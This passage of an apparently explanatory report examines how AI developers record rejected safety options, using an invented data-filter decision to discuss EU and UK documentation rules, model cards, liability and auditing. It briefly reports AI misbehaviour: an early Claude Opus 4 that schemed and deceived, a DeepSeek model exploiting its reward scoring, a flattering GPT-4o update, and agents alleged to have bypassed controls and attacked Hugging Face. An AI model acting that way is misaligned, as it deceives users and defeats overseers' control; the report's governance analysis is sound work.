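The limits on who gets the entry may matter more than its length. Suppose a downstream developer (a company that builds its own products on another company's model) uses the chatbot's model in an app for pharmacists but does not install the classifier. The app then relies on refusal training alone, the design that the original developer rejected as too weak. Under the form, the downstream developer receives an account of the data filtering but not the decision rationale, so it might never learn that the original developer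 was relying on the classifier.

The supplier can ask for more information, but someone there has to think of the question. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to give downstream developers further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to protection for trade secrets.

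The same chapter requires signatories to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. An official could compare these versions. For example, if the 2026 form listed the filter as too expensive and the 2027 form left the filter out, the official could ask whether the price had changed.

### The most capable models

The Code has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to write a Model Report for the AI Office before releasing such a model. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain how the developer decided to proceed, and describe every safety measure in place and its limitations.

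This makes the report similar to a safety case, but in both documents the chatbot's developer could still justify the remaining risk without mentioning the filter.

The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs. These conditions resemble those for reopening ADR 14 but cover only some of the same cases. If the estimated risk rose to 1 in 200, the argument that the risk was acceptable would probably fail. If the filter's price fell to £500,000, the developer would no longer have grounds for rejecting it, but would have no obvious reason to update the report because the risk would be no higher than before.

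The Code could close this gap by treating safety measures the way it treats security against theft and intrusion. An appendix lists specific security measures, and a developer that departs from one must use an alternative and explain in the Model Report how it meets the same objective. The Code also lists safety measures, starting with filtering training data, but only as examples, so a developer can skip the filtering without giving a reason.

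The simplest improvement would be to turn the examples into a similar list of defaults. However, researchers know less about which safety measures work than about how to secure a computer network, so an official list could steer developers towards measures that later prove weak. That is a good reason not to make the measures compulsory, but a weaker reason not to require developers to explain why they left one out. A developer could answer that it had tried the measure and found it useless, and the AI Office would benefit from knowing that.

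Developers must also keep some records that they do not routinely send to anyone. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to keep track of the "key decisions that form part of their systemic risk assessment and mitigation". Signatories that rely on a particular best practice or more advanced method to comply with the chapter must also keep their justifications for choosing it. The AI Office can ask for both.

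Rejecting the filter looks like a key decision about mitigation, so ADR 14 would probably fall under this duty. The chapter's recitals support this reading, because under them signatories are to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues similarly about another part of the Model Report, the description of how the developer wants its model to behave. This description must include any detail that could significantly affect the risks, the paper argues, because the AI Office needs it to judge whether the safeguards are appropriate. The AI Office would need to know about the filter for the same reason.

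However, Signatories need not keep these decisions and justifications in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. A developer with no decision records could therefore search old emails three years later and assemble an explanation from people who already know how the model turned out. The chapter's ten-year retention period applies to the descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures, and the chapter sets no separate period for key decisions.

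### Britain's field for alternatives

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is less demanding than EU law in most ways, but it includes a field that EU law lacks, called "Alternatives considered", in the section on a tool's description and rationale. Public bodies use the standard to publish records of algorithms that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The guidance estimates that a team with the information to hand can complete a whole record in three to five hours.

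The guidance illustrates the field with an imaginary council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. The council considered keeping its old spreadsheets but rejected them because only one member of staff understood them and the system could fail if that person left. This is a specific reason that a reader can assess. The council also says it considered "a range of technical options" with schools and parents' representatives, but does not name them.

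Parents would probably care more about those technical options. The algorithm uses a proprietary machine-learning model to estimate each child's travel time to school, whereas the old system measured distance. A family whose child narrowly missed a place might ask why the council had not kept the simpler measure, which they could check on a map. The council could have answered by adding a sentence such as "We rejected straight-line distance because it ignores rivers and bus routes." The official model answer therefore encourages public bodies to justify using an algorithm, but not their choice of algorithm.

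UK central government departments have had to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) since 2024. They and other public bodies had published 59 records by May 2025, and a new version that month refined the prompts for every field, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Das and Guha (2026) counted 133 British records in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers and Inventories*.

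Das and Guha found the British records almost complete. Six that also appeared in a European database had an entry in every field they examined, and the others averaged 99.6%. But they examined only fields they could compare between countries, such as a system's purpose, its stage of development and the role of human staff. They did not include the alternatives field, so their results do not show how often public bodies fill it in. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that officials analysed the published records in March 2026 to see whether they improved public understanding and trust, but gives no results. No completion rate for the alternatives field appears to be public.

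Even a high rate would be only modest evidence, because the school example would count as complete. A more useful study would check how many records name at least one technical alternative and give a reason for rejecting it. With fewer than 200 records, one person could do this in a week or two.

The register also misses rejected tools that never reached a pilot. The guidance encourages teams to start a record while they are designing a tool, but they are not expected to publish it if the tool is never piloted, so the public cannot see which of these tools the government abandoned or why. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes an exception. In 2022 two English police forces published a record of a tool for assessing the risk of further domestic abuse before they had put it into use, and promised to add an impact assessment before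 deployment. By 2025 they had not updated the entry, and Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

No outside body checks the British records, and public bodies face no penalty for leaving them out of date. But journalists and campaigners can read the published records, unlike the EU form, and ask questions without a regulator's help. Pi and colleagues cite a case in which civil society groups used the register to investigate the government's algorithms.

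If an alternatives field is added to other documents, people may leave it blank. The American federal inventory in Das and Guha's study covered 21 of their 23 topics, more than any other register, but its entries were on average only 54.9% complete. Argentina's register covered five topics and was fully complete. Longer forms may well get worse answers, although the near-complete British records suggest that this is not inevitable. For a safety decision, a blank field would still be better than no field, because the AI Office would see that something was missing.

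### Model cards and system cards

Developers have more freedom with the documents they publish themselves. The original model card format, which researchers at Google proposed in 2019, has sections on intended uses, training data, test results and ethical considerations, but none on design alternatives. Later cards are much longer, and most of the added material is about testing.

OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, reports that the company filtered harmful material out of the training data, particularly dangerous knowledge about biology. If a card does not mention filtering, readers cannot tell from it whether the developer used a filter. Cards like OpenAI's also show that filtering is feasible, so a critic of the invented chatbot could cite them when asking why its developer did not use a filter.

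Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 comes closer to recording a rejected option. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic included that advice in the card and released a later version. Outsiders can therefore look for the same behaviour in the later version. They learn less about the options Anthropic still had, such as whether it considered delaying the release for longer or restricting who could use the model.

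System cards often compare a new model with the developer's previous ones. This helps readers judge progress, but a previous model may be safer only because it is less capable. An ALARP argument needs a comparison between the released model and the same model with one more safeguard. To report that comparison, developers would have to build the second version or at least estimate how it would perform.

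### What developers publish about dropped approaches

Some developers disclose more about their failures than any regulator requires. The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, explains how the company trained a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, and includes a section on two unsuccessful attempts. In one, DeepSeek tried to reward each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. It found that steps were hard to define, that checking them automatically was unreliable, and that the model learned to exploit the scoring system. In the other, it tried a search method that had worked for the board game Go, but text offers far more possible continuations than Go does. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove either approach unworkable.

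Another laboratory can use these reasons to decide whether to try the approach again. It may be worth trying if the laboratory can reliably check individual steps, because one of DeepSeek's main objections would no longer apply. But the section does not give the number of runs, the size of the models or the results, so readers cannot tell how much weight the failures deserve. The section also concerns performance, and a developer has less to lose by admitting that a training method failed than by admitting that it rejected a safeguard.

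Open training logs provide the missing detail. In 2022, Meta published its engineers' running notes on training the OPT-175B language model alongside a paper. The notes show that the team switched to a simpler training algorithm to stop the model from becoming unstable, saw progress stall, and switched back. Outsiders can follow such decisions in order and see what the engineers knew at the time, which makes it harder to revise the reasons later. But a log also includes everything else that happened, such as broken machines and restarts, and it begins only when training does. It therefore usually misses the most important rejections, such as a decision not to filter the data, because they are made earlier.

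Retrospectives are easier to read and often more candid about judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, and it later concluded that this was the wrong decision. The rejected option was to hold back the update. Readers learn which evidence the company trusted and which it overrode, and at the next release they can ask whether it now gives testers' impressions more weight. But OpenAI wrote the account after a public failure, and a company that ignored a similar warning but avoided a public failure would have little reason to publish one.

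Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, explains a design choice whose results could not yet be known: how far to govern Claude with fixed rules and how far to rely on its judgement. Anthropic mostly chose judgement, but kept a few absolute rules for the most dangerous cases. The constitution also records the advantages of the option Anthropic mostly rejected. It says that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for users to talk a model out of. It then argues that rules cannot anticipate every situation and that training a model to follow them rigidly may teach it the wrong lessons about its own character.

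Of all these accounts, this one is the most like a good decision record because it includes the strongest argument for the other side. A critic who thinks predictability matters more can say exactly where they disagree, but they cannot check the disagreement against data because the constitution does not include test results for a version of Claude trained mainly on rules.

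## Deciding what can be written down: liability, trade secrets and security

If a developer writes down the best argument for a safeguard it rejected, someone who later sues may use that record against it. Company lawyers may want engineers to record less, or nothing. They have the most reason to worry in the United States, where claimants can usually obtain a company's internal documents before trial and many product cases depend on whether the company could have chosen a safer design.

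### What a claimant has to prove

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided foreseeable harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Twerski and Henderson (2009) write in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that design claims in the overwhelming majority of American jurisdictions reach a jury only if the claimant has plausible proof of such an alternative. The two law professors helped write the Restatement, so they had a stake in finding that courts agreed with it. They acknowledge exceptions, including states that judge a design by the safety consumers expected.

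The alternative has to be a safer version of the same kind of product. Twerski and Henderson say that American courts have never held a whole category of product defective because its risks outweigh its benefits. A victim could therefore argue that a chatbot needed a data filter, but probably not that nobody should sell chatbots.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) finds that most decisions on digital products have examined individual design features, though at least one treated an entire AI chatbot as a product. It also describes a judge's ruling that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, protects decisions about publishing but not about design. If other courts follow that ruling, claimants will have more reason to ask for design records.

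### What ADR 14 gives each side

If the invented chatbot were available in the United States and somebody used it to make a pathogen, a victim who sued would have to show that the developer could have used a safer, affordable and practical alternative, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. In ADR 14, the team concedes that the filter is safer. The record also links to a costing, which suggests the team thought it could build the filter. Without the record, the victim would have to pay experts to establish these points.

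ADR 14 would also help the victim prove causation. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The developer estimated that the filter would remove 60% of the risk, which implies roughly a 60% chance that it would have prevented this attack.

The developer could use the same figures in its defence. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies Judge Learned Hand's negligence formula to AI safeguards. Under the formula, a company is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). For one extra safeguard, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, so P × L is the £1.2 million a year of expected harm in ADR 14. The burden is £6 million a year, so on these figures the developer was not negligent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that American design-defect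 law has moved towards a negligence standard, so the same comparison would probably matter to a design claim. A calculation that does not satisfy the British ALARP duty might therefore be a successful defence in an American court.

The victim's lawyer would then look for a cheaper precaution. The smaller filter for scientific papers would cost less than the harm it avoids, so it passes Hand's test. But it removes only 30% of the risk, so the victim would need further evidence that the filter would have stopped this attack, such as proof that the attacker used information from those papers.

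The fact that the team never considered the smaller filter would not protect the developer, because the court would ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, not whether anyone at the company had thought of it. If the developer keeps no records, such a claim is more expensive to bring, but a well-funded claimant can still bring it.

ADR 14 gives lawyers a better reason for caution because it shows that the developer knew of a safer design and rejected it to save money. A claimant could cite this to seek punitive damages, which American courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Some jurors will also dislike any document that weighs lives against money.

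The date on the record helps the developer. Twerski and Henderson note that most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale. If filters became ten times cheaper in 2028, ADR 14 would help to show what the developer reasonably believed in March 2026. However, ADR 14 commits the developer to reopening the decision if the price falls below £1.2 million. If that happened and the developer released another version without reconsidering the decision, a claimant could quote that condition against it, so a team should write down only conditions that somebody will check.

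Lawyers can usefully review the wording. If an engineer writes that the chatbot is "unsafe without a filter" when the team found a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, a lawyer should correct that. But a record that leaves out the filter or its estimated benefit would be false by omission.

### Meetings without notes at General Motors

General Motors (GM) took 11 years to deal with a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to at least 13 deaths. Its board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, described the committees GM had created to consider vehicle changes. Some employees told the investigators that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.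 The switch had passed through many committees, but Valukas could not establish who had made the decisions.

Investigators of GM's ignition switch flaws conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM had many documents that a claimant could search, but far fewer that explained its choices.

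According to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the report had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost. That may be right, but a trade-off made in a meeting without notes might leave no evidence, so good minutes would have cleared the employees more convincingly.

The missing notes didn't keep GM out of legal danger either. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that company lawyers had failed to heed warnings about possible punitive damages. The case shows how hard it is to reconstruct a decision afterwards, even with the company's cooperation. It doesn't prove that better notes would have led GM to fix the switch sooner, since the investigation found many other failures.

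### Design choices in the cases against OpenAI

American states have begun suing over the design of chatbots. Kentucky brought the first state action in 2026, over the human-like design of Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Several states have since sued OpenAI. The states' allegations are unproven, but they show what kinds of evidence claimants look for.

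Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns a rejected option, which was to test a model for longer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and replaced months of testing with one week. It also alleges that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff when they asked for more time. PPC Land reports that Florida's claims include strict liability for design defect. Seven private suits filed in California in November 2025 similarly claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

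Florida relies on press reports and employees' accounts, not a formal decision record, for the decision to shorten testing. Witnesses can describe a rejected option even if nobody wrote it down. In a Tennessee case against Meta, a former executive testified that Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. A company that kept no record at the time can answer such a witness only with later recollections.

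Florida also quotes the personal diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Elon Musk's case against the company. The quoted entries concern money and OpenAI's corporate structure, not model design. But they show that banning formal records offers limited protection, because people still write diaries, emails and messages, usually with less care.

Florida also points to missing documents. It cites reports that nobody wrote up the inquiry into Altman's conduct after the board dismissed and reinstated him. It also says that the board asked for proof that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4 and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. Florida can use these gaps to argue that OpenAI's oversight was poor, though they don't prove that a product was defective.

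California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how it tests its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models during experiments, and that agents running on such models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Testers can have good reasons to remove safeguards, since they need to learn what a model can do without them. A record of why OpenAI rejected testing with the safeguards on, and how it planned to contain the models instead, would help a court judge whether its reasons were good enough. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models bypassed its controls and says it is adding isolation and monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

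More internal documents may emerge. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 states demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and on ChatGPT's tendency to flatter them. Eight states that sued in October argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Any record of a less agreeable version that OpenAI tested and rejected would interest both groups. None of these cases has yet shown how a court would treat a careful record like ADR 14.

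### Disclosure under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

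A European claimant does not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. A product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market. A court would consider the rejected filter as one circumstance among many. If the court found the chatbot defective, the developer could not reduce its liability to the victims by pointing out that a criminal had also contributed to the harm.

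A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court may require the evidence in an easily understandable form. If the developer doesn't comply with the order, the court must presume that the product is defective, although the developer can try to rebut the presumption. Withholding ADR 14 could therefore harm the developer more than disclosing it.

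Avoiding such records altogether may not protect a developer, even though the presumption seems to cover only evidence that the developer actually has. The directive contains another presumption for complex cases. A court must presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. Claimants could plausibly argue that a large language model is complex enough to qualify. A developer with no records would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

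ADR 14 could weaken the defence that a developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The record shows that the team knew its model might give dangerous answers if users bypassed both safeguards. However, the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, regardless of what this team wrote down, so published research on data filtering could defeat the defence just as well.

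European claimants' right to compensation normally expires after ten years, so the company may have to explain in 2036 why it rejected the filter in 2026, possibly after everyone who made the decision has left.

### What competitors and attackers could learn

Companies also object to disclosure because rejected designs can be valuable. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the drafters of the EU documentation form to remove or revise several entries that it said could expose trade secrets. These included departures from standard model architecture, exact amounts of data and the methods for generating artificial training data. The paper proposed that developers report how their architectural choices affect a model's behaviour, without describing the design itself.

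That compromise would suit many rejected options. The chatbot developer could report that its filter would cut the risk by 60% and cost £6 million a year without explaining how the filter selects texts. Those figures would be of little use to competitors, who would gain more from the record of the 90 failed classifier experiments because they could skip the same ideas. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger for withholding failed attempts to improve performance than for withholding a decision to leave out a safeguard.

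The same paper also proposed narrowing the duty to describe how developers deal with harmful training data, so that it covered only material whose unsuitability is legally clearer, such as images of child sexual abuse. Texts on dangerous biology, many of them legitimate science, would probably have fallen outside it. This would have gone well beyond protecting secrets, because regulators would have lost the information they most need to ask about the filter.

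Security is a more serious reason for withholding details. An attacker who reads ADR 14 learns that the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, so it may be worth spending weeks trying to bypass the refusals and the classifier. Some attackers would guess this anyway, particularly if other developers advertise their filters and this one does not. Details of the classifier's failures are much more useful to attackers, because a list of the dangerous requests in the 4% that it misses would be close to a set of instructions.

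The developer should publish its decisions without the details that would help attackers. For example, it can say that it rejected a filter, and why, without revealing the requests it missed or the testers' methods. If even knowing that a gap exists would help attackers, the developer could delay publication until it has closed the gap, but it should still give the regulator the full record immediately.

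### Who gets to read the record

Legal privilege offers the most secrecy. In the United States, it generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, and an engineer cannot make an ordinary design record privileged by copying it to a lawyer. A developer could reasonably ask its lawyers for a separate, privileged opinion on whether it might be liable for rejecting the filter. But if it recorded the engineering reasons only in that opinion, later engineers might never see them, and the developer could not easily use them in its defence without giving up the privilege. A company can also give up the protection if it decides that openness will serve it better. GM released Valukas's report even though it was marked as privileged.

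Confidential filing lets a court or regulator see a document that the public cannot, though courts may insist on narrow limits to what is withheld. In December 2026 an American judge refused OpenAI's request to seal all the ChatGPT conversations of the school shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but allowed the company to hide tactical advice and guidance on making weapons, according to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*. The ruling covered a user's conversations rather than design records, but by similar reasoning a developer might be able to hide its classifier's weak points and still have to disclose the price of the filter.

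Heavy redaction can also defeat the purpose of giving a document to a regulator. California complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If a developer redacted the two probabilities from ADR 14, a regulator would learn that the developer had rejected a filter but could not judge whether that decision was right.

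With tiered access, the developer keeps one full record and gives each group of readers as much as it can safely have:

| Reader | What the reader receives | What the reader cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The rejected filter, its cost, both probabilities and the reason | Check the estimates against the evidence |
| Engineers and their AI agents | All of ADR 14, but not the testers' methods | Repeat the attacks without permission |
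| Outside auditors and regulators | ADR 14 and all its evidence | Publish the sensitive parts of their findings |

For the filter, readers lose less information under this arrangement than under the alternatives, because even the public version contains the main reason. The public must still trust the auditor. The developer should mark every omission and say what kind of information it removed, so that readers do not mistake a shortened record for a complete one.

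Developers may hesitate to give regulators a full record if private claimants can then demand it. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else. American law makes an exception for documents that banks give their supervisors, and legislators could create a similar one for AI safety records. Too broad an exception would hurt victims, so it should only stop claimants from obtaining a privileged document merely because a regulator has seen it. Claimants should still be able to demand ordinary engineering records such as ADR 14.

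## Checking a record: what auditors and regulators can verify

An outside auditor who receives ADR 14 and all its evidence still has to decide how far to believe it. The developer wrote the record, chose the evidence and wants the auditor's approval. Brandes separates four questions that people tend to run together when they judge a file like this:

| Question | Brandes's term | What it takes to answer it |
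|---|---|---|
| Is the form complete? | Conformance | A computer program |
| Are the answers specific enough to use? | Adequacy | A careful reader |
| Is the record true? | Fidelity | Evidence from outside the record |
| Was the decision right? | Merits | A judgement about the decision itself |

The bad version of ADR 14, which listed removing all biology as the only alternative, is complete in form but too vague to use. It is also misleading, though nobody could tell that from the text alone.

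Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and somebody with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. A record can be sufficient even if the decision is wrong. In one of Brandes's invented records, a rule flags any change made to a clinical trial's main outcome after patients have begun to enrol. An automated system wrongly applies the rule to a change made before the trial started. The record truthfully gives the rule and the dates, so a reader can apply the rule again, get a different answer and object.

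A regulator who has only the short rationale in the EU's Model Documentation Form can judge whether the rationale is specific, but needs the underlying files to check whether it is true.

### Ten questions for any decision

Brandes turns these uses into ten questions and tests them on a format someone else designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account, and platforms send those reasons to a public database in this fixed format. The middle column gives Brandes's grades for what that format can record, and the last column applies the same questions to ADR 14.

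| Question | EU database format | ADR 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody propose, and who? | In part | In part: no proposer |
| Why was the matter in doubt? | No | Yes: both probabilities are estimates |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | Yes: four linked items |
| Who decided? | Yes | Yes: the safety and training leads |
| Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Yes | In part: it compares cost with harm but does not defend that test |
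| What is the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Yes | Yes: version 3, with a check before the next training run |
| What does the decision not establish? | In part | No |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No | Yes: the filter's price and the level of risk |
| Can a reader work it out again? | No | Yes, apart from the expert estimates |
| How can somebody challenge it? | No | No |

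The EU format covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. The law requires platforms to tell the affected user how to appeal, but the public database has no field for this information. ADR 14 covers doubts and conditions better because its writer wrote for later engineers, but an outsider who wanted to object to ADR 14 would not know where to do so.

Providing a field for an explanation does not guarantee that people will give one. Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to grade them and then checking the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied in a date so that it could upload the statement. The sample is too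 small to give a rate for all platforms. But if regulators required developers to fill in a field for rejected options, some would probably enter whatever text allowed them to submit the record.

### What software can check

The cheapest automatic test is schema validation, in which a program compares a file with a template and rejects it if a required part is missing or has the wrong type. Brandes wrote three invented records and made 164 defective copies, each with a single fault:

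| Fault | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts conflict, or the record is dated long after the decision | 30 | 0 |

The 113 misses are unsurprising because Brandes designed those faults to fit the template, so the proportion cannot be used to estimate how often validation would miss faults in real files. More worryingly, in another test the record still passed after Brandes blanked everything the template allowed, including all 19 fields that answer the ten questions.

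Brandes wrote three more checks, for blank answers, missing fields and conflicts, to catch the remaining faults, and they did. Checks like these are worth running because they take almost no effort. For ADR 14, a script could confirm that every rejected option has a reason, that each link leads to a fixed version of the evidence, and that the team wrote the record soon after the decision (within 24 hours, by Brandes's default).

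Software will still accept boilerplate. Brandes's published examples passed every check, although five records on unrelated subjects contained identical instructions for challenging the decision. A script that compared the files would have found the repetition. Software will also accept lies. Brandes rewrote one record so that a split vote looked unanimous, and the false version passed every check and read well. An auditor would need the voting system's log to expose it.

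### Reasons at the time and reasons found later

A developer can justify rejecting the filter with a sound reason that played no part in the decision. When American courts review government agencies, they guard against this by judging an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied that rule to the ending of DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who came to the country as children stay and work. In 2017 the acting head of the department ended the programme, saying only that it was unlawful. Nine months later her successor defended the decision with three reasons, including new ones about immigration policy. The court refused to consider the new reasons because they came after the decision. It explained that people cannot respond properly to reasons that keep changing,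 and that a late reason may be one that merely suits the agency in court. The department could expand on its original reason, or make a new decision and give new reasons.

An auditor can use the same distinction. Suppose someone misuses the chatbot in 2027, and the developer then says the filter would have weakened its medical answers. That may be true, but the only reason recorded in ADR 14 is cost. The developer can fairly add detail about the cost. If it now thinks medical answers matter more, it should make a new decision and mark ADR 14 as superseded.

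The rule binds federal agencies, not companies, and it has critics. Justice Kavanaugh thought that making the department decide again before a court could consider the new reasons was an empty formality. One appeals judge has since suggested that the rule may not cover pure questions of what a statute means, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*. An auditor can be more flexible than a court and treat a late reason as weak evidence until an email or minutes show that somebody raised it at the time.

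Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, seem to recommend the opposite. They argue that nobody designs software in a fully rational order, because designers learn important facts late, make mistakes, reuse software from other projects and sometimes pick an idea because they have been wanting to try it. They say a team should still write the documents that a rational process would have produced. Mathematicians similarly publish a clean proof and leave out the muddle that led to it, since readers care whether the theorem is true, not how it was found.

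This is good advice for a guide to how a system works. A new engineer does not need to read about 240 classifier experiments in order. Parnas and Clements also record every alternative they considered, and why they considered and rejected it, so they would not have left out the filter.

Parnas and Clements's advice to rationalise design documents is bad advice for a record that an auditor will use to judge what people did. If the team adopted its classifier partly because another project had already built one, a rationalised document would omit that reason and give better ones. Parnas and Clements also want a team that changes its design to rewrite the documents as if the change had been there from the beginning. If the developer added the filter in 2028, a rewritten ADR 14 would hide the two years in which the chatbot ran without it. The team should leave its dated records unchanged and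 write a separate, rationalised guide that links to them.

### How people respond to record-keeping

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people tamper with records. It reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited through the research participant website Prolific. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Their organisations used the systems for work such as hiring, purchasing and logistics, so the results may not carry over to companies that build frontier models.

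Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the change was positive. When asked about individual employees, 22% said they had seen people change their behaviour, often for the better. One wrote that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what mattered. However, 23 respondents had seen employees resist record-keeping or try to evade it. One described people making mass changes to data so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

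Chappidi and colleagues also list ways people may undermine record-keeping while appearing to comply, such as adjusting the timing of entries, describing events favourably or falsifying records. The researchers raise these as possibilities and did not count instances of them. Brandes, summarising the survey, presents them as things respondents described, which makes the evidence of falsification look stronger than it is.

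The survey cannot show how common tampering is. The only account of it came from an unverified written comment, and other respondents may have seen it without mentioning it. The account does suggest an inexpensive precaution. An auditor can ask for copies of the file from before the audit, request another a few months afterwards, and compare all three.

### Auditing ADR 14

Before opening the file, auditors should agree on the exact claim they are testing, the records that would settle it and who writes those records, as Zhao (2026) advises in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. "We considered safer designs" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the developer, before it began training version 3, considered every safeguard against pathogen misuse that other leading developers had described publicly.

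Next, before reading ADR 14, the auditor lists those safeguards from other developers' model cards and published research, because somebody who has just read the record will tend to think in terms of its three options. The list might include the full filter, a smaller filter for scientific papers, and a rule that only verified researchers can ask detailed questions about pathogens. Of these, ADR 14 covers only the full filter.

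Not every omission is a fault. The U.S. Supreme Court does not expect agencies to consider every conceivable alternative, but in the DACA case it faulted the department for ignoring an obvious one, which was to end the programme's benefits and keep its protection from deportation. It cited an earlier case about a rule that cars must have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency scrapped the whole rule because the seatbelts would not work well, without considering an airbags-only rule, to which that objection did not apply. Similarly, the £6 million price of the full filter is no reason to reject a smaller one that costs £500,000. The auditor should concentrate on omitted options that the recorded reasons do not rule out. A good reason that the developer thinks of during the audit would not show that it considered the smaller filter in 2026.

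The auditor then looks for straw options. A serious proposal usually leaves traces, such as a costing, a meeting or a person who argued for it. If nobody can name who suggested removing all biology from the training data, and nobody priced it, it was probably never a real option. A real proposal may also appear in an unusually weak form. ADR 14 cites version 2 of the filter costing and version 3 of the risk estimate, so the auditor should ask for the earlier versions. If the first risk estimate was 1 in 150 a year, for example, removing 60% of that risk would have avoided £8 million of expected harm, and the filter would have been worth its price. The team may have had a good reason to revise the estimate, but it should be able to show that reason.

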